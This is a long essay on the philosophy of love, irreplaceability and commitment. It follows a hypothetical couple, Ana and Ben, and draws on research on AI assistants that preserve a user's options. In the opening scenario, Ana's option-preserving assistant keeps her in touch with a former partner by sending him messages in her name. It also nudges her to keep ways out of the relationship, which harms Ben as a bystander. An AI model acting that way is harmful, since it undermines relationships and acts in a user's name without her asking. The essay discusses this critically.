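# Irreplaceable relationships and the cost of keeping alternatives open

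## What does it mean to keep someone's alternatives open?

Irreplaceability, in the philosophy of love and friendship, is the idea that nobody else could take a particular friend's or partner's place without loss, even someone similar or better. Many philosophers accept this idea, and some also hold that a close bond depends on the people in it giving up alternatives. Economists and psychologists have approached the same question by studying what people do when they can easily leave or when their choices stay open. The question now has practical importance because some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want to build assistants that aim to keep a person's options open.

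Suppose Ana and Ben have been together for six years and are deciding whether to marry and move to a town where only Ben has work. Ana uses an AI assistant built to keep her options open. It suggests a short lease in the new town, keeps her job applications active, and occasionally reminds her of old friends in the city. Nobody designed it to break couples up, and each suggestion seems sensible on its own.

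The assistant is practising option preservation, which means acting so that a person can still reach many different futures. People do this for themselves and each other all the time. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket is preserving an option. So is a father who persuades his fourteen-year-old daughter to keep studying mathematics because neither of them knows whether she will want to be an engineer.

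Whether keeping someone's alternatives open is harmless depends partly on what the alternatives are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), a survey article, defines a fungible thing as one that something relevantly similar could replace without any loss of value. Money is the standard example, because someone who swaps two five-dollar bills for a ten loses nothing. A thing is irreplaceable if no substitute could take its place without loss. A child who leaves her stuffed rabbit on a train will not accept a new one from the same factory, and she is not mistaken about the new rabbit's quality. Ben can be irreplaceable to Ana without being the funniest or kindest man she has ever met. If he were fungible, she would seem to have a reason to do what philosophers call trading up, which is to leave him for anyone with more of the qualities she loves in him.

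A particular relationship is a bond with a specific individual or group, valued because it is with them and not as one instance of a type. Someone with a toothache will accept any competent dentist, but someone who misses her brother wants him specifically. A person can have both attitudes toward the same individual. Ana may want to live with Ben because she needs somebody to split the rent with, which any solvent adult could do, and also because she wants to grow old with him.

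Irreplaceability is different from exclusivity and commitment, though the three are easily confused. Exclusivity means reserving something for one person, such as sex, romance or a role. It can also cover smaller things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Annette Baier's observation that lovers allow each other a tender amusement at their embarrassments that they allow no one else. If Ben is the only person who may laugh when Ana forgets a colleague's name at a party, he has an exclusive privilege. Commitment is a settled intention or undertaking to stay with a person, without reconsidering whenever a better prospect appears. A man who has promised to see his sister through chemotherapy does not reconsider when a friend offers him a cheap week in Portugal. He might make the same promise to a second sister, so commitment does not require exclusivity. Irreplaceability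 does not require commitment either, since a friend someone lost touch with years ago can be irreplaceable even if no commitment remains.

### Leaving, replacing and comparing

Saying that Ana's alternatives are open could mean that she has a way out, in that she can leave Ben and bear the consequences, whether or not anyone else is waiting. It could mean that she has a substitute, a specific other person or group available to take Ben's place. Or it could mean that she keeps comparing Ben with other people, real or imagined. These often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other two.

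Suppose Ana has savings, a profession she could take up again and a lease she can end at a month's notice. She could leave, though nobody is waiting for her and she goes years without thinking about it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which two agents are in separate locked rooms and only one has a key. The agent with the key has more "empowerment", a measure of how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next, even if it never chooses to use the key. The example doesn't require anyone to be waiting outside.

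In a different version of the case, Ana and Ben are married, her right to live in the country depends on the marriage, they share a large debt, and she has no income of her own. She cannot leave without consequences she could not bear. Marco, whom she dated before Ben, has said he would take her back, and her assistant keeps them in touch by sending him birthday messages in her name. But Marco cannot resolve her residence permit or the debt. Ana therefore has a substitute for Ben but no way to leave him, and she never compares the two men.

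Suppose there is no Marco, but the permit and the debt remain. Each evening Ana scrolls through photographs of her friends' husbands and judges Ben less funny than one and less ambitious than another. She makes these comparisons even though she has nowhere to go and nobody to go to.

The assistant's suggestions in the original case have different effects. The short lease makes leaving easier and need not do anything more. The job applications also make leaving easier, but an interview invitation makes Ana ask herself again whether she wants to be where she is. Old friends are the hardest to classify. A friend in the city may have a spare bed Ana could use if she left, but the friend is also worth seeing for her own sake and is no rival to Ben. She becomes a substitute for him only if Ana or the assistant starts to treat her as someone kept ready to take his place.

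### Why engineers proposed it

Engineers wanted this kind of assistant mainly because it can help without knowing what the person wants and is less likely to do something irreversible.

Working out what people want is difficult because, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out, they may pursue their goals badly, not know their goals, or change their minds. A machine that infers a goal from someone's behaviour and pushes towards it may therefore push the wrong way. The paper compares helping people without inferring their goals to raising a child, since a good parent equips the child to make decisions that matter rather than deciding the best outcome in advance.

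*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to put this into practice, illustrates the idea with doors. A person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to guess her goal settles on B and fails to help. A robot that tries to increase the number of different places she can reach opens both B and C. It doesn't open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

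They also ran a simulation in which four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. A robot could move the blocks but could not see where the person wanted to go. One version of the robot guessed her goal, and another widened her options. The option-widening robot succeeded in every trial. The guessing robot also succeeded every time when it had two candidate goals and one of them was correct, and the person arrived faster, in about 2.6 steps against 4.8. But its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from its list, and was 50% when it treated every square as a candidate. It sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person was heading for, and she then stood next to it and waited, which gave the robot no further clue about her goal.

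So the argument from ignorance is strong when there are many possible goals or the helper's list of them is wrong, and weak when the goals are few and known. While Ana is undecided, there are good reasons for her assistant not to guess what she wants. Once she has said plainly that she wants to marry Ben and live with him, her assistant is closer to the situation where the assistant that guessed did better.

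In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue that human goals change and that an observer cannot reliably identify them. Their proposed assistant therefore forms no beliefs about what a given person actually wants and instead considers the wide range of things she might want. They offer as an untested hypothesis that such an assistant would be useful as well as safe. They also mention a compromise, in which the assistant starts out ignorant of a person's goals and gradually learns them.

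The other motive, avoiding irreversible mistakes, comes from a more general problem in designing machines that act. A robot told to carry a box across a room should not smash a vase in its path, even if nobody mentioned the vase. One remedy is to reward the robot for being able to put everything back as it was. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains why this fails when the task itself can't be undone. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and this reward would penalize breaking an egg as much as setting the kitchen on fire. The paper instead proposes rewarding the robot for remaining able to do other tasks later, such as putting flowers in the vase, which it couldn't do if the vase were broken.

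That creates a new problem, because people close off possibilities too. If someone is eating lunch, the lunch will soon be unavailable for any later task, so the robot has an incentive to take the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any possibility that would also have disappeared under a default, such as the robot doing nothing. Ana's assistant evidently doesn't do this. If it had stayed silent, she might have signed a long lease and let her applications lapse, and an assistant that ignored losses that would happen by default would have had no reason to step in.

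Heitzig and Potham's assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible step, because the instruction might be a mistake and because the delay gives the person longer to choose. It would eventually obey, because people can't achieve their goals if their instructions are never carried out. In one of their examples, someone who makes a mistake one time in ten has to confirm once.

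Most of this work uses toy worlds or pure theory, but Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to fill in the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer faces a real decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The result is encouraging, but the study is small, and the difficulty about Ana and Ben cannot arise in programming because a half-written program is no worse off if the programmer might still take it in another direction.

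### What might be wrong with it, and what might be right

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* says that perhaps the main risk of its approach is that pursuing a person's goal may leave her with fewer options. For example, a family with a new child has many fewer places to go on holiday, "yet we do not want assistive agents to stymie families from having children". Marrying Ben and moving to his town is the same type of goal.

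The worry about relationships goes beyond obstructed goals. Ana might marry Ben and make the move, yet find that staying ready to leave makes the marriage shallower than the one she wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick held that lovers form a "we" and make together some of the decisions each used to make alone. These plausibly include where to live and whether to take a job. An assistant that works only for Ana keeps turning those decisions back into ones she makes alone.

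Ben has a stake in this too, because he may be about to put years into a house and a job in that town on the assumption that Ana will stay. A month-to-month lease gives him a reason to hold something back. Yang and colleagues found a crude analogue in simulation. They trained assistants to help one user while a bystander pursued its own goals nearby. In 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence over events than it had alongside a reference assistant. The analogy is limited because the simulated bystander needs a clear path to a square on a grid, while Ben wants Ana to stay, which she has the right to refuse.

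The rival view is that open alternatives make staying a free choice. John Locke illustrated it in the passage now taught as *Locke's analogy of the locked room*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, then locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. Locke concludes that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, since he could not have left. If the move leaves Ana without work, money or friends within reach, she may be as content as Locke's man, but neither she nor Ben will be able to say that she could have left.

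Two philosophers of love discussed in the Stanford survey support this. Neera Badhwar objected that on Nozick's view a person could never abandon a love once formed, however much the other person changed, and that this would be addiction, not love. Marilyn Friedman proposed thinking of a couple as a federation, in which two people act together on many matters but each can still act separately. On her account, love can increase the autonomy of both.

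The dispute extends to marriage law. In an essay reproduced by Hume Texts Online, David Hume held that laws permitting voluntary divorce and laws binding one man to one woman for life are equally lawful, but differ in convenience and usefulness to society.

The worry and its rival largely concern different things. Locke's man needs a key, but he does not need a second companion waiting in the corridor or a habit of rating the one he has. Someone who shares the worry can still say that merely being able to leave does damage, because a person who can always go may never settle into the relationship. A defender of open alternatives can reply that being able to leave is not worth much if there is no one else to go to, and that Ana can hardly claim to have chosen Ben if she has never let herself think about a life without him.

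## Why is a loved person not replaceable by someone equally good?

Suppose Ana does let herself think about a life without Ben, and a friend asks why she loves him. She will probably say that he is funny, that he is patient with her mother, and that he tells her the truth when she asks for it. Most people answer by listing qualities, and the trouble is that other people have those qualities too. Written out, the puzzle is a short argument:

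1. Ben's qualities are what justify Ana's love for him.
2. Whatever justifies an attitude towards one thing justifies it equally towards anything else with the same features.
3. So Ana has equally good reason to love anyone with Ben's qualities, and better reason to love anyone who has more of them.

Philosophers call the claim about Ben's qualities the qualities view. The principle about like cases is hard to give up because it works well for other attitudes. *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability* (Díez and Iacona, 2021) gives the example of a swimmer who fears a shark because it is a predator with strong jaws. She would be just as right to fear another shark like it. But it is hard to find a set of qualities in Juliet that would lead Romeo to love every young woman who had them, and it seems absurd that Ana should have a reason to replace Ben with a funnier man.

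Some philosophers have accepted the argument, or something close to it. In Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima teaches that people love only the good. A lover should begin with one beautiful body, notice the same beauty in other bodies, and then move on through souls and sciences to the good itself. Christopher Grau points out in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* that individual people then matter only as instances of goodness, so anyone equally good would do. Pascal wrote that smallpox, which can destroy a woman's beauty without killing her, will end the love of a man who loved her for her beauty. Since people can also lose their judgement and memory, he concluded that nobody ever loves a person, only qualities.

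Grau thinks Pascal saw only two candidates for what Ana loves, a featureless soul or a bundle of qualities that someone else could also have. Grau borrows a reply from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A table is a particular thing that is brown and wooden, not a bare something behind those qualities or a collection of abstract properties. In the same way, Ben is a particular man who has his qualities, and Ana can love him. This answers the suspicion that there is nobody there to love, but Grau admits that it does not explain why she should love Ben and not another man with the same qualities.

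### The duplicate friend

No two real people share all their qualities, so a defender of the qualities view might reply that the problem never comes up. Grau therefore imagines a case in which it does. A close friend is leaving for a planet exactly like Earth, where she will pursue the same life with the same success. A perfect copy of her, who laughs at the same things, will take over her job and responsibilities here. Her friends will have the copy but will never hear from the original again. Grau expects most people to find this disturbing. He then imagines that you are the one leaving. If your friend heard about the copy and didn't mind, you might wonder whether she had ever loved you.

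Grau also had a real case in mind, a $2.3 million project to clone a dog called Missy so that her owners could go on loving in the clone what they had loved in her. He thought the owners were not sentimental enough, while other critics thought they were too sentimental about a pet.

Derek Parfit, by contrast, thought that love should extend to a replica of the loved person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to make a replica of herself. Parfit claimed that he would and ought to love the replica, since she has Mary's whole psychology and a body exactly like Mary's. By "ought" he meant that the best kind of love would extend to the replica and that he could fail to love her only for a bad reason, not that he had a moral duty to love her. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, notes that Parfit was discussing an imaginary world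 of people who live on through a series of replicas. But Parfit also held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whatever produces it, which commits him to the same conclusion about people in this world.

Parfit accepted that people prefer the original but thought the preference irrational. Grau replies that people reasonably care about where things come from, and that a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* lacks the history that connects the original with the artist. But he doesn't think history alone makes a thing irreplaceable. A collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix owned will accept any of them, while one who wants the guitar Hendrix played at Woodstock will accept only that one. According to Grau, a shared past makes a lover irreplaceable in the same way as the Woodstock guitar. Nobody else has spent those six years with Ana, making decisions with her and answering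 for them.

The duplicate case is good evidence against Pascal because it shows that many people care about something besides a person's qualities. It is weaker evidence against Parfit, who was talking about what people ought to care about. Díez and Iacona doubt that intuitions settle even that much. If the Capulets secretly exchanged Juliet for a replica one night, Romeo would love the replica until he found out. Díez and Iacona find no clear intuitive answer to whether he would have reasons to go on loving her.

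### From the couple to the individual

One argument is that love changes who the lovers are. Robert Nozick, the source of the phrase "trade up", held that lovers form a "we", an idea discussed earlier in connection with joint decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that lovers pool their well-being, so that what is bad for one is bad for the other, and that each acquires a new identity as part of the couple. Someone who finds an interesting article may leave it for her partner to read, because one of them reading it is enough. If being half of this couple is part of who Ana is, then replacing Ben would mean losing part of herself, and finding a funnier man would do little to make up for that.

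Nozick also considered the more modest answer that switching causes harms such as heartbreak. Joel Van Fossen objects in *Finite Love* that this gives Ana a reason to stay but doesn't change her judgement that someone else would be better. Similarly, a tenant who stays in a damp flat because moving is expensive does not think the flat irreplaceable.

Neera Badhwar objects that a love nobody could ever abandon would be addiction, and this has some force against the shared identity. But emigrants and former priests, for example, do give up parts of their identity, and Nozick could say that Ana would lose part of herself if she left Ben and still allow that she could leave. A more serious difficulty is that she would lose just as much whether she left him for a better man or for nobody. Nozick's account therefore explains why leaving hurts, but is less helpful in explaining why the better man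 is no substitute.

Friendship is a useful test of Nozick's account because friends, unlike his lovers, seldom want the world to see them as a unit. Yet the person in Grau's duplicate case is a friend. In "Impersonal Friends" (1991), Jennifer Whiting thought it a mistake to explain concern for another person by making her interests part of one's own, which she called "unnecessary and potentially objectionable colonization". A woman who sits with a friend after an operation does it for the friend's sake, and need not think of the friend as an extension of herself.

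Badhwar's "Friends as Ends in Themselves" (1987) belongs to the same discussion. If a man plays chess with his neighbour only for the practice, a stronger player would suit him better. If he values her as an end, for her own sake, a more useful person seems beside the point. This rules out replacing a friend with a better means to something else, but not with an equally good end. Grau takes the example of an ornate frying pan from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Someone might value the pan for its own sake and still be perfectly content with another just as ornate. So a friend has to be more than an end to be irreplaceable. Díez and Iacona read Grau, Whiting and other philosophers as looking for what else is needed in a shared history.

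Robert Kraut gave the most precise version of that idea in "Love De Re" (1986), where he compared loving a person with using a proper name. On an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions the speaker associates with it. Kripke showed that people can refer to someone even when those descriptions are wrong. Someone whose only belief about Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist" is mistaken, but the belief is still about Chubby Checker, because past uses of the name lead back to him. The word "stapler", by contrast, applies to anything that fits the description of a stapler.

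Kraut argued that love for a person works like a name. Ben's jokes may have drawn Ana to him, but she now loves Ben himself, and her love does not transfer to whoever best fits his description. Kraut would test what someone loves by asking how she would react to a substitute with the same features. If she would accept the substitute, she loves the features. The philosopher David Cockburn, whom Grau quotes, mocks the opposite view. On that view, a father who does not know his son well might learn that another child better fits his beliefs about the boy, and would have to conclude that his distress over his own son had been misplaced.

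Amélie Rorty replied to Kraut in the same year. She quoted Yeats's remark that only God could love a woman for herself alone and not for her yellow hair. People who long for such a love, she thought, are worried about whether love will last. She also objected that rigid attachment achieves constancy by ignoring change. She preferred a love in which each person sees the other accurately and changes as a result, even though they may change so much that they cannot go on together. Grau answers that Rorty misunderstood the comparison between love and names. A name stays with its bearer through any amount of change, but this implies nothing about how devoted a lover should remain. He seems right, because even if Ben changes and Ana stops loving him, the love she had was for him and no one else.

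Kraut does not explain why the love is justified. Díez and Iacona imagine a couple, Alf and Betty, who move in together. After a year, Alf spends every night at home playing video games with his friends. He is still the same person, so if Betty's love had nothing to do with his qualities, she would have no reason to stop loving him. Many people would say that she does have a reason.

### A worth that everyone has, and a past that only two people have

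David Velleman argued in a 1999 article that love is justified by the loved person's worth as a person, which doesn't depend on how they compare with a rival. He drew on Kant's distinction between things with a price, which people can exchange for something of equal price, and beings with dignity, which have no equivalent. For Velleman, every person has this dignity because every person can value things rationally, and love is a vivid awareness of it in one person. If Ana loves the way Ben walks, his walk matters as an expression or a reminder of his worth as a person. Velleman wrote that the right response to such worth is "an unwillingness to replace her or to size her up against potential replacements". Kieran Setiya (2014) defends a similar view on which being human is enough to make someone worth loving.

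Everyone has this worth equally, so Ana cannot find someone who has more of it than Ben. But Ben's rivals have it too, as do strangers. In the 2026 article *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, Errol Lord objects that on Velleman's account a man has the same justification for loving his wife as for loving a repulsive colleague or Charles Manson. Velleman can reply that people see this worth only through someone's physical appearance and behavior, and that nobody gets to see many people in that way. That would explain why Ana does not love a stranger in another city, but not why she loves Ben rather than his brother if she knows both well.

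Setiya accepts some of the surprising consequences. He thinks anyone has sufficient reason to give priority to the needs of any human being they can think about as an individual. Lord points out that a man would then be as justified in rescuing his dentist's receptionist instead of several strangers as he would be in rescuing his wife instead of them, and suspects that his own wife would object.

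According to Niko Kolodny's relationship view, Ana's love for Ben is justified because he is her partner, in a relationship that is itself valuable. If she meets a kinder man, she does not have the same reason to love him, because he is not her partner. Lord rejects this view but concedes that, until his own proposal, it gave the best explanation of why people ought to love those they are close to and need not love everyone who is equally good.

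His main objection is that the view makes being lovable depend on having relationships, so an orphaned hermit with none would be unlovable, however good he was. The view also has trouble explaining how love begins. When two people meet at a party and one is quickly and reasonably taken with the other, they hardly have a relationship yet. Díez and Iacona add that there can be good reasons for unrequited love.

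It is also unclear why the past should count at all. Someone who stays in a bad job because she has already given it ten years is making a mistake, and Ana might be making the same one if she counts her six years with Ben as a reason to love him. Kolodny can reply that he requires the relationship to be valuable, and six years of contempt would not qualify. But if the relationship is valuable partly because Ben is kind to her, his qualities are again part of the explanation. Díez and Iacona raise a related problem for the appeal to history. Suppose it matters to Alf that he and Betty painted their house together. It is not obvious that he would love any other woman who had painted a house with him. A defender could say that Alf values that particular week with Betty, which nobody else can share. That seems correct, but it depends on Alf already caring about Betty in particular.

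Van Fossen's solution is to distinguish being worth loving from being worth staying with. An exact copy of Picasso's *Guernica* deserves the same aesthetic appreciation as the original, but only the original gives people a historical reason to value it. Similarly, Ana's years with Ben can give her a special reason to value him without making him more lovable than other men.

On Harry Frankfurt's view, Ben is valuable to Ana because she loves him, rather than the other way around, so Frankfurt didn't need to look for a justification for her love. Her love gives her reasons to help and protect Ben. Frankfurt considered love mainly a matter of the will, a stable set of motives that guides and limits what a person does. He wrote that he loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing in particular about them. He also imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter. He wasn't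 sure how he would react, but he was sure he wouldn't conclude that he had been wrong to love her as he did, as if his love had depended on believing there was nobody like her.

Díez and Iacona criticize an idea related to Frankfurt's, which they find in the philosopher Peter Goldie, that Juliet's value for Romeo depends on his loving her. They point out that nobody could justify fearing a shark by saying that the shark is bad because they fear it. Díez and Iacona don't apply this comparison to Frankfurt, but it could be used against him too. He could reply that love is a different kind of attitude from fear. Lord objects that if nothing can justify love, then nobody is lovable, and people hope to hear otherwise from their partners, though he also warns that Frankfurt's position may be less extreme than its reputation. Frankfurt's account is most convincing about parents, though even there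 Van Fossen suggests that a parent knows an unborn child is innocent, vulnerable and dependent. It is less convincing about Ana, who could say a great deal about why she loves Ben and would be surprised to learn that none of it counted as a reason.

### The best case for qualities

People want others to love them for what they are like, and they think something has gone wrong when a woman loves a man she considers thoroughly vicious. James Lewis, in *The aesthetics of coming to know someone*, thinks the qualities view explains both facts better than its rivals. He also thinks philosophers have rejected it too quickly because they describe qualities too crudely.

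He compares a person with a favourite album. Someone loves the album for its vivacity and musicianship, and hears on good authority that another band has made one with more of both. This gives her a reason to listen to the new album, but not to like the old one less. She also can't like the new one yet, because she hasn't heard how its vivacity works in the rhythms and the playing.

A sense of humour is similar. "Ben is funny" could describe a clown or a man with a dry wit. To know how he is funny, Ana has to know that he notices pomposity quickly, that he teases powerful people and leaves weaker ones alone, and that he can tell when a joke would be unwelcome. These are still general qualities, and another man could have them all, but Ana could not discover them by glancing at a man who "comes along", as the objection usually puts it. Lewis thinks that even if a trusted friend who knew both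 men told her the other was better, she could not properly leave the decision about whom to love to someone else.

Lewis concedes that the more thoroughly she knows the other man, the less absurd it becomes to say that she has more reason to love him. His defence may explain why Ana shouldn't prefer a handsome stranger to Ben, but it may not apply to Marco, whom she dated and whose humour she may know in as much detail as Ben's. Lord objects more generally that Lewis has shown only how hard it is to know someone's qualities. The original objection was about what reasons there are given all the facts, whether or not Ana knows them.

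Hichem Naar argues in *The possibility of fitting love* that Ben's qualities, as they show themselves in his relationship with Ana, give her reason to love him. His patience would be a reason as the patience she has lived with for six years. Díez and Iacona answer that she could have been in a relationship with his replica instead, and would then have experienced the replica's patience in the same way.

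Van Fossen's defence drops the idea that more is better. We can weigh two parcels against each other to see which is heavier, or weigh one to see whether it is heavy enough. He thinks judgements about whom to love should be of the second type. Someone who is trustworthy enough is worth having as a friend, even if someone more trustworthy lives across town. What love requires sets the standard, not who happens to be available, so choosing someone "good enough" is not settling. The standard is vague and varies with the relationship. People rightly ask less of a brother than of a friend, although Van Fossen allows that Nero's brother could reasonably have given up on him.

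His view helpfully explains when a person should change partners. If Ana were living with an abusive man and could be with a kind one, Van Fossen thinks trading up would be right, because the abusive man is no longer worth loving and the kind one is. But the threshold does not settle whether Ana may swap one partner for an equally good one, since Marco may be good enough too. Van Fossen leaves aside why people may not switch to someone equally worth loving, which he says is a different problem.

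Díez and Iacona accept that beloveds are replaceable in one sense. They distinguish the reasons a person has on her evidence from the reasons she has given the facts. Suppose a man walks to a supermarket that is normally open on Friday afternoons, not knowing that it has just closed unexpectedly. On his evidence he has a good reason to go, but given the facts he does not. Now suppose a replica of Ben has every quality that gives Ana reason to love Ben. On her evidence she may have no reason to love the replica, since she may know nothing about him, but given the facts she has the same reasons to love him as to love Ben. Díez and Iacona admit that they have no argument against someone who insists that love by its nature rules out this kind of replaceability.

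A reason to love the replica is not a reason to stop loving Ben or to leave him, and Díez and Iacona distinguish questions about love from questions about whether to continue a relationship. A mother who has a second child, as lovable as her first, does not have to choose between them. The original argument supports replacing Ben only if Ana can love just one of the two men. Friends rarely have to make such a choice, but couples often do, depending on how much exclusivity they think they owe each other.

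### Soulmates and old spouses

Lord tries to keep both Ben's jokes and the worth that everyone shares as reasons for love. He describes one couple at two ages. In "Soulmates", Italo and Ifrah are young and find each other completely compelling, and Ifrah would be annoyed to learn that Italo's only reason for loving her is that she is a person. In "Old Spouses", Ifrah has stayed much as she was, but Italo has become secretive, irritable and reckless. It might be acceptable for her love to fade, but Lord thinks it would be monstrous to forbid her to go on loving him. The young couple seem to need reasons based on particular qualities, but Ifrah's later love needs a reason that still holds after Italo has lost those qualities.

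Lord's solution is to compare dignity to the colour red. Every red thing has to be some exact shade, such as scarlet or crimson, yet all red things have redness in common. Similarly, every person has dignity, but each has it through particular features. Ifrah's include her wit, her integrity and perhaps even her walk, and young Italo loves her for them. Old Italo has lost the features Ifrah first loved, but he now has dignity through different ones, just as a thing can change shade and still be red, so she can love him as he is now.

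The colour comparison also partly answers the problem of trading up. Someone who loves the grace of a Holbein portrait need not love a Renoir more because it is more graceful, since the Renoir has a different grace and may strike him as sentimental. But Lord accepts that a rival, Becca, could have wit of exactly Ifrah's kind and show more of it. He appeals to Italo's relationship with Ifrah to explain why Italo should not leave her for Becca.

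Kolodny thinks the relationship is the basic reason for love, whereas Lord thinks it strengthens other reasons. Similarly, an exhibition's last day makes the reasons to go more pressing if the exhibition is good, but is not in itself a reason to go. Everyone has some reason to love Ifrah, but because she is Italo's partner, his reasons are strong enough to require him to love her. Italo has no such relationship with Becca, so although he can appreciate her worth, he may not devote his life to her as he does to Ifrah. But if Ifrah were abusive, he could have strong enough reasons to stop caring about her.

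This clearly improves on the relationship view in one respect, because it allows that the orphaned hermit is lovable. But it answers the problem of trading up almost exactly as Kolodny's view does, as Lord acknowledges. Kolodny has to explain why a shared past should justify love, and Lord has to explain why it should strengthen the reasons for love. Lord also allows that two people might have dignity in exactly the same way. A perfect copy of Ifrah would then be as lovable as she is, and would lack only the marriage.

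### Does it matter that Marco exists?

Nearly all these philosophers think that Ana should not treat Ben as exchangeable, and even Parfit's replica has to be exactly like the original. That doesn't mean she would love Ben better if there were fewer men in the world. Suppose Marco, who is single and as kind and funny as Ben, moves into the next street without Ana knowing.

On the accounts that rest on history, Marco's arrival changes nothing relevant to Ana's love for Ben. It does not alter the six years that matter to Grau and Kolodny, or the fact that her love, which Kraut compares to a name, is for Ben. Her motives, which matter to Frankfurt, are also unchanged. Velleman and Setiya go further, because on their views the world has always been full of people whose worth equals Ben's, so if love is possible at all, it must be possible in such a world. Lord agrees, and would let Ana appreciate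 Marco's worth if she met him. For Lewis and Van Fossen, Ben is as funny as he was last week and still good enough. Only the crude qualities view gives Ana a new reason to switch to Marco, and even that reason does not make Ben any less lovable.

Suppose she finds out and starts comparing Ben with Marco. Velleman would object if she were considering Marco as a potential replacement. Troy Jollimore, a philosopher who defends a version of the qualities view, holds that when someone loves properly, other people's merits no longer count as reasons to love them instead. Van Fossen thinks this condemns too much. A man can notice that his wife is less creative than some famous poet and love her no less, just as someone can admire the yellow in *The Starry Night* more after seeing how Van Gogh used yellow in his sunflowers. It would be wrong for the man to conclude that his wife was less worthy of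 his love. Van Fossen is persuasive about comparing qualities, but Velleman's objection is to considering Marco for Ben's place, which is different from comparing their jokes.

Nozick comes closest to saying that keeping alternatives open counts against love. On his account, lovers who form a "we" give up some of their power to decide alone. If Ana keeps her job applications active so that she can leave whenever she likes, she may be keeping to herself a decision that Nozick thinks she should share, whether or not Marco exists. But Nozick requires only that lovers want to form a "we", and a woman who is still deciding whether to marry may want that but be unsure how soon.

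Whether a year of Marco's messages would make Ana pay less attention to Ben is an empirical question that none of this settles. It also doesn't settle what Ana and Ben should promise each other. Lewis thinks commitment is part of how loving relationships ought to go, not part of what justifies love. Philip Pettit's work on robust goods makes the matter harder for Ana, because he argues that love depends partly on what a person would do in circumstances that may never arise, such as Marco turning up at her door.

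## Does commitment mean giving alternatives up?

If Marco turned up at the door, Ana's love for Ben would already give her a reason not to treat the two men as interchangeable. Whether she is committed to Ben is a separate question. People who say that commitment means giving up alternatives can mean at least three things. They may mean that the alternatives have to be absent, so that Ana is committed only once she can no longer go to Marco. They may mean that the alternatives can remain as long as she doesn't weigh them. Ana could then be committed even though she knows Marco lives in the next street, because she doesn't consider him when she plans next year. Or they may mean that she has to face the alternative and turn it down, so that a woman who never had a chance to leave has not yet shown commitment.

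Each claim can be about a way to leave the relationship or about a substitute for it. Anyone who asks Ana to give up her alternatives should say which of the two they mean.

### Promising them away

Marriage vows are the most familiar attempt to remove alternatives. After Ana takes a vow, Marco is still there, but she may no longer choose him. Gheaus, in *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*, quotes Brenda Almond, who defends the strictest version, marriage that rules out no-fault divorce. Almond admits that such a marriage may deprive the spouses of other friendships and relationships that would have enriched them. She thinks this loss is worth accepting because the marriage gives many people a solid basis for a life plan.

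Dan Moller's "An Argument Against Marriage" (2003) argues that marriage vows are risky because romantic love often fades. People usually marry because they love each other and hope to go on doing so, but the number of divorces and of couples who stay together miserably gives them good evidence that they may not. If Ana vows to stay with Ben for life and then stops loving him, she will have to either keep a promise she no longer wants to keep or break one of the most serious promises she ever made. People don't normally make promises when they know there is a good chance of ending up in that position. For example, a singer who is losing her voice doesn't sign a contract for thirty years of concerts. Ana may feel sure that she and Ben are different, but many people who are now divorced felt just as sure about their own marriages.

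This argument counts only against promising Ben that she will never leave. It gives her no reason to leave him or to look for anyone else, and she could live with him for forty years without a vow.

Iddo Landau replied in "An Argument for Marriage" (2004) that couples can partly control the odds that their love will last. Those odds depend a good deal on how the two people treat each other, and a commitment gives them a reason to make the effort when they would otherwise drift apart. Ana's own chances may therefore differ from the figure for all couples, just as a non-smoker's life expectancy differs from the average.

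Landau has a point, but it is hard to know how strong it is. According to Gheaus, some philosophers think people can keep romantic love alive, for example by revisiting places where they were happy together. Others think such efforts have only a limited effect, and still others think commitment does harm because it lets spouses take each other for granted. Many couples also divorce despite trying hard.

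A more serious weakness in Moller's argument is that it applies best to an unconditional vow made for love alone. Gheaus points out that marriages usually provide other things, such as economic security, familiar company and someone to bring up children with, and these may be worth keeping a promise for after the romance has gone. A commitment can also have conditions. Healey (2023), in *Breaking Up and the Value of Commitment*, gives the example of promising to attend a best friend's wedding. The promise is worth having even though both friends know that a family emergency would excuse an absence.

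### Leaving them unweighed

Joseph Raz's account of reasons explains how an alternative can remain available without counting in a decision. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he described Colin, who has promised his wife that he will decide about their son's education purely by what is best for the boy. If Colin sends his son to a fee-paying school, he won't be able to give up his job and write the book he has in mind. The book is as strong a reason against the school as it was before the promise, but the promise is a reason for Colin not to act on it. Raz called such reasons exclusionary because they exclude certain other reasons from the decision rather than outweigh them.

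If Ana's love were only a very strong reason to stay with Ben, a sufficiently charming Marco would outweigh it, and she would have to keep checking how charming he was. If her commitment instead excludes Marco's charm as a reason to leave, it doesn't matter how charming he is. The exclusion has limits, as Colin's does. Ana can rule out "Marco is funnier" as a reason to leave Ben and still leave him if he becomes violent.

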